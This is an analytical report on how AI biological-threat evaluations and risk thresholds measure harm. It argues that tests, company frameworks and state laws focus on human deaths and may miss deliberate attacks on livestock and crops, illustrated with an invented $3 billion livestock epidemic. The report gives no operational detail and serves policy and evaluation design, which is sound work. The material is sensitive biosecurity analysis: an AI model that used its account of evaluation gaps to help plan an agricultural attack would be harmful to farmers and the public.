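# Harm targets and consequence measures in AI biological threat evaluations

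## How a biological threat evaluation turns a test result into a judgement of risk

A biological threat evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone cause harm with a disease agent or a toxin. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and governments and independent organisations run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, which safeguards to add and who may use it. Testers usually consider an outbreak among people and measure harm by the number of deaths. However, diseases of farm animals and crops can also be used as weapons, and the harm they cause is mainly financial loss and damage to public trust.

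OpenAI released the language model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after SecureBio, an independent evaluator, had tested it for biological risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about research on viruses, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than earlier models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and worse on two tests of wider biological knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the model meets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and released it with safeguards.

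None of the test titles in SecureBio's summary refers to livestock or crops. Neither do the titles of the eight biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life scientists. Those eight include virology troubleshooting and a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells. Titles are weak evidence, since a general virology test can include questions about animal viruses, but nothing in either list suggests that any test was designed to measure the harm a model could do to livestock or crops.

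### What the tests measure

Each of these tests is a capability evaluation, which measures what an AI system can do, or help a person do, so that somebody can judge the risk. The simplest kind is a question set like the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, so the score measures what the model knows, not how much a member of the public could get out of it. Other evaluations give the system a task to carry out. Where the real task would be dangerous, testers use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an example in which Sequitur Research asked the model, in simulation, to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and then design a check on its own results.

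A model's own score does not measure how much a person gains from using it. This gain, called uplift, is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other resources available. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his co-authors, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, compare AI users with people who have only the internet. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) describes an early OpenAI trial that made the same comparison. Fifty participants had the internet and a chatbot, fifty had the internet alone, and biosecurity experts marked the accuracy of their written answers from 0 to 10. Neither this trial nor a similar one at the research organisation RAND found a statistical difference between the groups, but both used chatbots that are now several generations old. Such trials would be hard to repeat for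 every new model. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous requests, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and concludes that they cannot replace tests of the model alone.

Biologists also use more specialised AI systems called biological design tools, which learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules or genomes. A guest in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) explains that such a tool may produce a sequence where a chatbot produces text. Sandbrink introduced the term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He expected language models mainly to give more people access to abilities that specialists already have, and design tools mainly to increase the maximum harm that skilled people could do. He acknowledged that much of this was speculative at the time.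 Since then, according to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute have reported 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria and not people, from genomes that AI helped to compose.

### From a score to a threshold

A test score becomes a judgement of risk when someone compares it with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. For GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026, the outcome of that comparison depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the figures for a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. The model scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. But it had refused some questions that it might have been able to answer, so OpenAI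 also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct. That score was 85.0%, above the company's indicative line of 80% for High capability.

With refusals counted this way, the model exceeded the threshold in three of four tests, and it kept its High rating. OpenAI adds that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels.

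A model's capability is only one component of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk itself. One option in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is for regulators to set limits on risk and let companies choose the capability thresholds.

### The expected-harm formula

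To get from ability to risk, analysts multiply three terms:

Expected harm = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm that a successful attempt does. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of people or groups who would try and the number of attempts each would make in a year. The analyst multiplies N, P and H for each scenario, once without AI assistance and once with it. The difference, added up over all the scenarios, is the extra harm due to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists four possible sources of that difference: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the harm.

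P is itself a product, because an attack consists of several steps and all of them have to succeed. For example, if an attack had three steps with invented success chances of 50%, 10% and 10%, P would be 0.5%. An AI system that made the 50% step certain would double P to 1%, and even better answers about that step could not raise P further. Help with the steps where people usually fail could raise it more. A high mark in virology is therefore evidence about some of the factors in P, but it is little evidence about N and none about H.

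A worked example in Walsh's paper shows where H comes from. Walsh used the accuracy scores from OpenAI's trial as stand-ins for the chance of success at each step, ran a simulation 10,000 times, and multiplied the overall chance of success by a consequence that he set, for simplicity, at 100,000 deaths. The result was 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which implies overall chances of 0.5% and 1.7%. The example covers a single scenario, so N does not appear. Walsh introduced deaths only at the last step, and they were not among the trial's measurements. If he had used a loss of $10 billion instead, the same percentages would have given expected losses of $50 million and $170 million.

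H contains two choices that are easy to overlook. The first is the harm target, which is what the attack hits (people, animals or plants). The second is the consequence measure, the unit for counting the harm, which might be deaths, illness, money or a rating of public disruption. These choices are separate, since an attack on people causes financial losses as well as deaths, and an attack on cattle may cause large financial losses and no human deaths. The target also affects the rest of the formula, because the people who would attack a wheat crop may not be the ones who would attack a city, and the work may require different skills.

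Whether AI changes H is disputed. Sandbrink worries that design tools could raise it. Walsh would assume equal consequences with and without AI until someone shows otherwise, because he sees no proof that AI reaches designs that traditional engineering could not, and because the toll of an outbreak depends on how people and governments respond. If Walsh is right, H cancels out when an analyst calculates how many times riskier a given model makes the world, so it is easy to forget. But H still determines the size of the expected harm, and so whether that harm exceeds any limit.

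### One target and one unit

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the formula to biology in search of a minimum threshold that all AI companies could share. They follow the method of Murray and colleagues, which sorts scenarios by actor, target and vector (the means of attack). They vary the agent and the actor, from a novice with basic scientific training to a state programme, but the target is always "civilian population". They justify this choice in half a sentence, saying that biorisk scenarios are usually framed around mass-casualty events from infectious agents.

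That describes common practice, which is a fair enough reason in a paper that has to compare thresholds companies wrote with mass casualties in mind. It doesn't show that attacks on animals or plants would do less harm, or that AI would help less with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends defining scenarios of concern clearly and assessing them one by one, because biological risks differ so much. Following that advice means considering the target as carefully as the actor.

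Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from biological attacks in casualties, which they call "the natural unit for bio". They measure cyber attacks in dollars, and could do the same for biology using the value of a statistical life, but that would add another contestable number. California's AI safety law SB-53 also already has a trigger in deaths (more than 50 in a single incident, or alternatively a billion dollars of property damage). This reasoning holds as long as the victims are people. If a disease infects only cattle, human casualties are zero, so N × P × H is zero however many attempts are made or succeed. The natural unit for such a disease would be money, which SB-53 uses for its other trigger.

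The paper offers no numerical limit for biology. Anterola and colleagues develop only P and give no values for N or H. They find that none of the three terms can be observed: sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, which P would require, and H is a hypothetical count. Experts can supply estimates, but there are no past attacks to check them against. The available tests do not make up for this, because Anterola and colleagues found none that covers the whole chain, leaves current models room to improve, and has backing beyond a single company.

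Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported results from a series of uplift trials. The uplift ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the signal level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

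Even when an evaluation measures harm by counting deaths, the choice of scenario matters. Anterola and colleagues concede that a limit designed around mass-casualty events would miss attacks that are orders of magnitude smaller but still large enough to meet the SB-53 trigger.

### Attacks on animals and plants

The missing record is that of deliberate attacks. Natural outbreaks offer some evidence about H, and the costs of outbreaks among farm animals have been documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Agroterrorism*, a 2007 report for the US Congress, uses the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 to discuss what an attack might do.

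Agroterrorism is the deliberate introduction of an animal or plant disease to cause fear, economic loss or social instability. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's definition, as quoted by Domestic Preparedness, is almost the same as the Congressional Research Service's. Other definitions are broader. *Literature Review Food Security as National Security* (2026), from the National Security Policy Center, includes attacks on the food system, and a definition from Iowa State University includes chemical and radiological agents. The Extension Disaster Education Network, which reproduces the Iowa wording, notes that no standard definition exists. The narrower definition is enough for tests of biological capability.

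The Congressional Research Service describes killing cows or plants in an attack on agriculture as a means to economic damage, unrest and loss of confidence in government. A count of dead animals would therefore be a poor measure of H, and a count of dead people would often miss the harm altogether. Much of the loss can fall on farms that the disease never reaches, because importing countries close their markets and shoppers stop buying the product.

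The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition of bioterrorism, which Domestic Preparedness also cites, covers harm to people, livestock and crops. An evaluation that considers only harm to a civilian population therefore tests for only part of what the definition includes.

Evaluators can sort disease agents by host, meaning whether they infect people, animals or plants. A zoonotic pathogen passes between animals and people, so it belongs in two of these classes. An evaluator who tests only for human pathogens will cover some that also threaten livestock, but will miss foot-and-mouth disease, which ruins livestock trade and very rarely infects people.

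The unit used to measure harm can also affect how a threat is classified. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, is a cattle disease that people can contract from infected beef. When Canada announced a case in May 2003, farm prices for beef there fell by nearly half, according to the Congressional Research Service. An analyst would treat the disease as a threat to human health if counting deaths, but as a threat to farming if counting dollars. Crop diseases seldom infect people, but a large enough outbreak could still affect them by making food scarcer.

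GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% in virology leaves open three questions that anyone designing this kind of evaluation has to answer: which hosts the tests should cover, which units to measure harm in, and what result should lead a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back.

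## Which harms biosecurity law and AI thresholds count

Government rules for weapons programmes, laboratories and exporters long predate the testing of AI systems for biological risk. They cover diseases of people, animals and plants, and some take account of economic loss. AI companies began publishing capability thresholds in 2023. Most of these thresholds name no host, but where companies describe the harm, it is usually mass death. State laws on AI count both casualties and property damage, which leaves considerable doubt about whether an attack that kills only cattle would qualify.

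### Treaties, criminal law and pathogen lists

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, defines its central prohibition by purpose and names no host. Article I forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference, one of the meetings where member states agree how to interpret the treaty, declared that the ban covers agents "whether they affect humans, animals or plants". The treaty also has no consequence measure, so a weapon against wheat is illegal even if it would ruin only one harvest.

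US criminal law is more explicit. For the federal biological weapons offences, section 178 of Title 18 of the US Code defines a biological agent as a microorganism or infectious substance that can cause death, disease or "other biological malfunction" in a human, an animal, a plant or another living organism. The definition also covers agents that can spoil food, water, equipment or supplies, or damage the environment. The offence is making or holding such an agent for use as a weapon, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that an attack would have killed anyone or how much money it would have cost.

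The United States also keeps lists of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only after registering with the government and passing security checks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the select agent programme. The Department of Health and Human Services lists agents that could severely threaten public health and safety. It considers how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The Department of Agriculture lists agents that could severely threaten animal or plant health, or animal or plant products. It considers, among other things, an agent's effect on "the production and marketability of animal or plant products".

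Marketability is a financial criterion. It lets the department consider that buyers would refuse the meat even if most of the animals would recover. Some agents that threaten both people and farm animals appear on both lists.

Within the programme, a group of agents called Tier 1 is subject to stricter security rules. The 2010 executive order that led to Tier 1 describes these as the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties, or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Any one of these effects is enough, so Tier 1 includes foot-and-mouth disease virus as well as Ebola virus. No other biosecurity rule comes as close to covering everything an agroterrorist might want to achieve, including loss of public confidence. However, the order provides no scale for measuring these effects, so officials have to judge them case by case.

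Export controls follow a similar pattern. About forty governments and the European Union coordinate theirs through the Australia Group, an informal body that publishes common lists of pathogens and laboratory equipment. One list covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, and another covers plant pathogens. An exporter needs a licence to ship anything on either list, however much harm it is likely to cause.

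Two US policies from 2026 are more closely related to AI. One of them, which the White House released in July, is a policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research and follows from an executive order of May 2025. The order defines dangerous research partly by its potential for "significant societal consequences". That phrase doesn't specify a host, and the order elsewhere mentions agricultural treatments alongside clinical ones, so work on a livestock disease could qualify. The previous policy, from 2024, had a general category that included threats to crops and animals, and a stricter one that applied only to pathogens that could spread widely among people.

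According to the Congressional Research Service, the July policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent that originated in computational work. Purely computational research, including developing software that could design new agents, remains permitted unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. The policy therefore restricts what laboratories may do with agents designed by an AI system, but places few restrictions on the system itself.

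The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, released on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers who check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's description of these duties does not specify whether they cover pathogens of humans, animals or plants. That will depend largely on the screening standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write. Under a 2024 federal framework, suppliers were to screen for sequences from agents on the select agent and export control lists, which include animal and plant pathogens as well as human ones. If NIST starts from the same lists, the new policy will cover all three. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers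 of AI models or design tools.

### A livestock epidemic that costs $3 billion

An invented case makes the AI rules easier to compare. Suppose that someone, with substantial help from an AI model, deliberately starts an epidemic among a country's livestock. No person falls ill. The total loss is $3 billion, made up as follows:

- $600 million for animals that die of the disease or that the authorities cull to stop it spreading
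- $300 million for disposal, disinfection and other control work
- $1.6 billion in lost exports
- $500 million from lower prices at home

The proportions of these losses differ in real epidemics, but the categories are typical. Under the biosecurity rules, the attacker has clearly used a biological weapon, regardless of the size of the loss.

### What AI laws count

Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad powers over AI, so the American rules that specify a level of harm come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", in a single incident. One way a model can do this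 is by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon.

The livestock epidemic seems to meet the conditions about the weapon and the incident, but it may not meet the monetary one. The act does not define "biological weapon", but both the treaty and Section 178 cover agents that harm animals, and California's Penal Code makes it a separate offence to use a weapon of mass destruction against animals or crops. One deliberate release is also plausibly a single incident, even if the disease then spreads to hundreds of farms.

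Cattle are property, so the $600 million for dead animals should count. The owner has lost the animal whether the disease or a vet killed it, and government compensation would move that loss to taxpayers without undoing it. It is less clear whether the $300 million for control work counts. Disinfecting a contaminated barn resembles repairing damaged property, but running checkpoints around healthy farms does not. Even if all of it counts, the total is $900 million, just below the limit.

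The remaining $2.1 billion is pure economic loss, the legal term for money that someone loses without physical damage to their property. Courts often treat it separately from property damage. In a nearly identical English case from 1965, *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, cattle auctioneers sued a laboratory over an alleged escape of virus that had closed their markets. The court held that the laboratory owed a duty of care to the owners of cattle at risk of infection, but not to auctioneers who had only lost business. After a large gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court similarly refused in 2019 to let local businesses recover purely economic losses in negligence.

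Because these cases decide who may sue for negligence, they do not settle the meaning of a safety statute, and a court might read "loss of property" more broadly. But they suggest that a farmer who has a healthy herd and no foreign buyers has not lost property in the usual legal sense. On that reading, the act's definition would cover a $3 billion loss only if more than a third of it were property damage. An epidemic with the same total cost would have met the definition's threshold if the authorities had culled $1.2 billion worth of animals and exporters had lost less.

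Anterola and colleagues faced a similar problem with cybercrime. Their baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. That figure includes response costs and spending on defence, whereas SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as an order of magnitude rather than comparing it directly with the legal limit. Estimates of agricultural losses would need the same care because they often combine the value of dead animals with lost trade.

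According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act has the same limits: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 had a casualty limit of 100 people and counted "damages to rights in money or property". Under that wording, a cancelled export contract might have counted as a right in money, but sales that a farmer only hoped to make probably would not have.

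Neither state prescribes a test for livestock disease. California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it, but the developer chooses the scenarios and the tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company for not testing for animal disease if it had never committed to do so. A regulator would have to argue that the framework failed to address catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and the property question makes that argument harder.

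The EU's AI Act sets no casualty or dollar threshold for systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents, but doesn't specify human, animal or plant hosts. An epidemic that closed export markets across several member states would fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

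The EU code also requires signatories to evaluate their models for each listed risk, so it goes further than the Californian act on testing. But a company could meet the requirement for biological attacks by testing only scenarios in which all the victims are people. Economic damage might matter more after an actual attack, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment.

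### What company thresholds count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines the broadest definition of financial harm with the highest threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of ..." in economic damage. Lost exports are clearly economic damage, so the livestock epidemic's whole $3 billion counts, but that is 1.5% of $200 billion, the smallest amount that fits "hundreds of billions".

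OpenAI uses this definition to help decide which areas of capability to track, but the thresholds within each area have their own wording. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating "known biological or chemical threats". That description covers animal diseases as well as human ones.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways, and only the first suggests a focus on harm to people. The first is to enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent". This refers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's highest category of bioterrorism agents, which it selects for their danger to public health. OpenAI describes the associated risk as millions of deaths and significant disruption of public life. The second is to be able, once connected to laboratory equipment,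 to carry out the whole process of making a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. Read literally, this wording could apply to a model whose abilities threatened only livestock, because foot-and-mouth disease virus is a regulated agent in the United States.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The reason was related to cyber attacks, not biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still relied on the existing thresholds.

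OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework's limits are much lower, at more than 50 fatalities or "$1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. If "property" applies to both "damages" and "losses", the livestock epidemic counts for $900 million at most and falls short. If "losses" also covers losses other than property, the epidemic counts for three times the limit. OpenAI may only have meant to paraphrase SB 53, but its wording also leaves out serious injuries, which the act counts together with deaths.

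The OpenAI document then sorts models into three tiers of CBRN capability. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical almost word for word, and none of the tiers refers to money or animals. So although a billion-dollar loss is part of the definition of systemic risk, it has no visible role in deciding a model's tier. OpenAI commits to estimating the severity and probability of CBRN harm. Those estimates could include an agricultural scenario, but OpenAI has not committed to including one.

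Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has thresholds called CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Under the February 2026 wording, a model reached CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerned damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. "Damages" could mean lives or money, and neither threshold specifies a host species. Because the policy attaches no figure to "catastrophic", it is unclear whether a $3 billion livestock epidemic would count under CB-1. It clearly would not count under CB-2, since COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

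Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 on 26 May to follow its threat model more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary of the change, describes the new criterion as whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This changes how much help a model must give to meet the threshold, but the summary indicates no change in hosts or in the unit of harm.

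Google DeepMind's threshold used to specify harm to people but has since become vaguer. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reproduces six companies' thresholds as worded in May 2025. Only DeepMind's mentioned casualties, referring to an increased ability "to cause a mass casualty event". DeepMind's September 2025 version refers instead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A livestock epidemic could now qualify if DeepMind considered $3 billion in harm severe, but the threshold gives no figure for severe harm.

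Amazon's wording, which covers help that would let a non-expert produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, also doesn't limit the harm to people. Researchers introduced that restriction later, when they turned similar wording into a study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines biological weapons broadly, as organisms or toxins used to cause disease, death or contamination. But it accepts only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The livestock epidemic would meet the paper's definition of a biological weapon but not its casualty threshold. The paper adds that other studies could choose a different scope, as long as they specify it in advance.

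The table compares the rules, using the February 2026 wording for Anthropic and the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind.

| Rule | Hosts covered | Units counted | Cut-off | $3 billion livestock epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | People, animals, plants | None | None | Prohibited |
| 18 U.S.C. 178 | People, animals, plants, other organisms | None, though it also covers spoiled goods and environmental damage | None | Criminal offence |
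| US select agent lists | People, animals, plants | Threat to health; marketability of farm products; for Tier 1, also the economy and public confidence | No figure | Covered if the agent is listed |
| Australia Group lists | People, animals, plants | None | None | Export licence needed if the agent is listed |
| US high-risk research policy, July 2026 | None named in the underlying definition | "Significant societal consequences" | No figure | Related research could be covered |
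| US synthesis screening policy, November 2026 | Depends on NIST standards | None | None | Depends on NIST standards |
| California SB 53 | None named | Deaths and serious injuries; property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Probably just below |
| New York RAISE Act | None named | Deaths and serious injuries; damage in dollars | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Probably as in California |
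| EU code of practice | None named | Effects on health, safety, security, rights and society | No figure | Probably covered |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None named, but Critical refers to a class of human threats | Deaths and grave injuries; economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Far below |
| OpenAI, governance framework | None named | Deaths; "property damages or losses" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Depends on the reading |
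| Anthropic CB-1 | None named | "Catastrophic damages" | No figure | Unclear |
| Anthropic CB-2 | None named | "Catastrophic damages" | Far beyond COVID-19 | Far below |
| Google DeepMind | None named | Expected harm | "Severe scale" | Unclear |

The two rules also set different ratios of financial damage to casualties. In SB 53, $1 billion corresponds to 50 people, or $20 million per casualty. If both phrases in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework take their lowest literal value, $200 billion corresponds to 2,000 people, or $100 million per casualty. These ratios are not estimates of what a life is worth, especially since both rules include injuries. Financial harm must be about five times as large, relative to the human limit, to qualify under OpenAI's definition as under SB 53. This makes it considerably harder for livestock and crop diseases to qualify, because they rarely kill or injure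 people.

### Why the two sets of rules differ

Part of the explanation is that the rules do different jobs. A treaty or pathogen list only has to establish what people may not make, hold or sell, whereas a capability threshold has to distinguish one AI model from another. Officials can add an animal disease to a list by showing that it meets the criteria, and the burden falls mainly on the laboratories that work with it. To add a kind of harm to a capability threshold, somebody must design a test, choose a baseline and decide what result is too high. The Frontier Model Forum says companies prefer capability thresholds to limits on risk itself partly because capabilities are easier to measure, although it accepts that these thresholds measure risk less directly.

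The people involved were probably different too. Congress gave the US agriculture department its own statute and list, so animal and plant diseases have had an official advocate in the select agent programme since 2002. The Frontier Model Forum based its brief on discussions among member companies and biosafety experts from universities, industry and government. They agreed that the core threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats. The brief discusses how skilled the attacker is, what "significant" means, which baseline to use and whether an attack would work in practice, but not who or what the victim would be.

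OpenAI gives the fullest reasons for its own choices. It says that it set the bar for severe harm high so that the gravest risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. It also has five criteria for tracking an area of capability:

- There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests must be able to measure the capability.
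- The harm must be severe.
- The outcome must be new, in the sense that people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

An attack on livestock would meet the immediacy criterion fairly well, because importing countries can close their markets within days. Whether AI makes such an attack newly possible is an open question that depends on evidence about attackers and their skills. The risk is hard to measure at present, but developers could write tests for it. The $3 billion epidemic clearly fails the severity criterion. However, OpenAI applies these criteria to whole areas of capability, not to each scenario within them, and biology already qualifies because of the danger to people. The criteria don't prevent OpenAI from also testing for smaller or different harms in the same area.

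The high bar is a reasonable way to set priorities. If evaluators have time for only a few scenarios, one that could kill millions of people should come first. The bar is less convincing as a reason to leave out financial harm altogether, since companies already count such harm in other areas. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, whether or not anyone would die. A company that treats disruption of computer systems as grounds for safeguards could do the same for disruption of food production.

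Looser wording alone would do little to bring animals and plants into the tests. Anterola and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied CB-2 to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Read literally, "many models already" met the threshold, because they gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic rejected this reading on the grounds that it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and changed the wording the following month. The company ultimately relied on the kind of attack it had in mind. If it has human epidemics in mind for CB-1 as well, it is unlikely to add a test just because "damages" could include dead cattle.

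Vague terms in a company's safety framework make it hard for outsiders to object to what it leaves out. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. A company with such a framework could leave out agriculture without breaking any commitment, or could claim to have covered it.

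The effect of the omission depends on the model's current rating. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a High rating in biology, so a concerning result on a livestock test would not raise its rating unless the result also met the conditions for Critical. The result could still show that the safeguards needed to cover more diseases. A livestock test could raise the rating of a model that falls short of High on human pathogens, because the wording of High covers any known biological threat.

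## Which hosts and harms the tests of language models cover

The best-known tests of language models either concern human pathogens or name no host. They measure what a model knows or will help with, so they don't count deaths, financial losses or disruption, and only the choice of questions reflects an assumption about who or what would be harmed. *BioTIER*, SecureBio's benchmark of refusals, is the closest to an agricultural test. Twenty of its 542 prompts belong to themes about farm diseases, and a model's responses to them show whether it will answer, but not whether the answer would help an attacker.

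### The question sets that developers share

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which requires a model to work out what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions, and 172 of them require the model to interpret an image. The language model Beam took only the other 107, so its score is not comparable with a score on the whole test.

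The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers methods that could serve medicine as well as misuse. The Beam report describes the questions without naming a host, so problems involving cattle or poultry viruses would fit its description. But a virology test can't cover the many serious crop diseases that fungi and bacteria cause.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from the same two organisations, covers pathogens that infect humans, not those that infect only animals. Its questions are also about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and biosecurity experts chose the pathogens for their potential use in weapons.

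A third set, which is older and public, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions are intended as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and 1,273 of them make up the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Academics and technical consultants wrote the full set at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

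Li and colleagues say they focus mainly on agents that could start a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, because they expect most of the new risk from biotechnology to involve transmissible agents. They also include some material on anthrax, which is highly lethal but not transmissible. Their reasoning supports putting pandemics ahead of anthrax, but it doesn't cover how either compares with a livestock epidemic. Their threat model doesn't discuss farm animals or crops as victims.

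WMDP is also a tool for unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Because WMDP-Bio covers little about animal and plant disease, a developer could remove the knowledge it tests, and so lower the model's score, while leaving the model's knowledge of those diseases largely intact. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that can hold only for the kinds of misuse the questions cover.

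LAB-Bench (Laurent et al., 2024) measures how useful a model is in biological research, but developers also cite it in safety reports. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, uses two parts of it, ProtocolQA and SeqQA. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a published laboratory procedure to which the testers have added an error, and picks the step that needs correcting. The report's version has 82 multiple-choice questions. SeqQA consists of 15 kinds of routine task with biological sequences.

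On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, against an expert baseline of 54%. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, replaces multiple choice with open answers and requires models to search for information or work from files. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model. These benchmarks test general laboratory skills, which are useful for developing both cattle vaccines and cancer drugs. LAB-Bench therefore covers agriculture only because it covers most of molecular biology.

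Developers reuse the same few tests, so any gap in them recurs across safety reports. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test both appear in the reports on Beam, Code World Model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Animal viruses as stand-ins for human ones

A test question about an animal virus may concern human disease rather than animal disease. Virologists often work with animal viruses because they resemble human ones and are safer to handle, and test writers who want to avoid hazardous material have the same reason to use them. In these proxy tasks, testers treat a correct answer as evidence about human disease. In a question about a livestock epidemic, the harm is the illness of the animals. Readers can tell the two kinds of question apart by asking what a tester would conclude from a correct answer.

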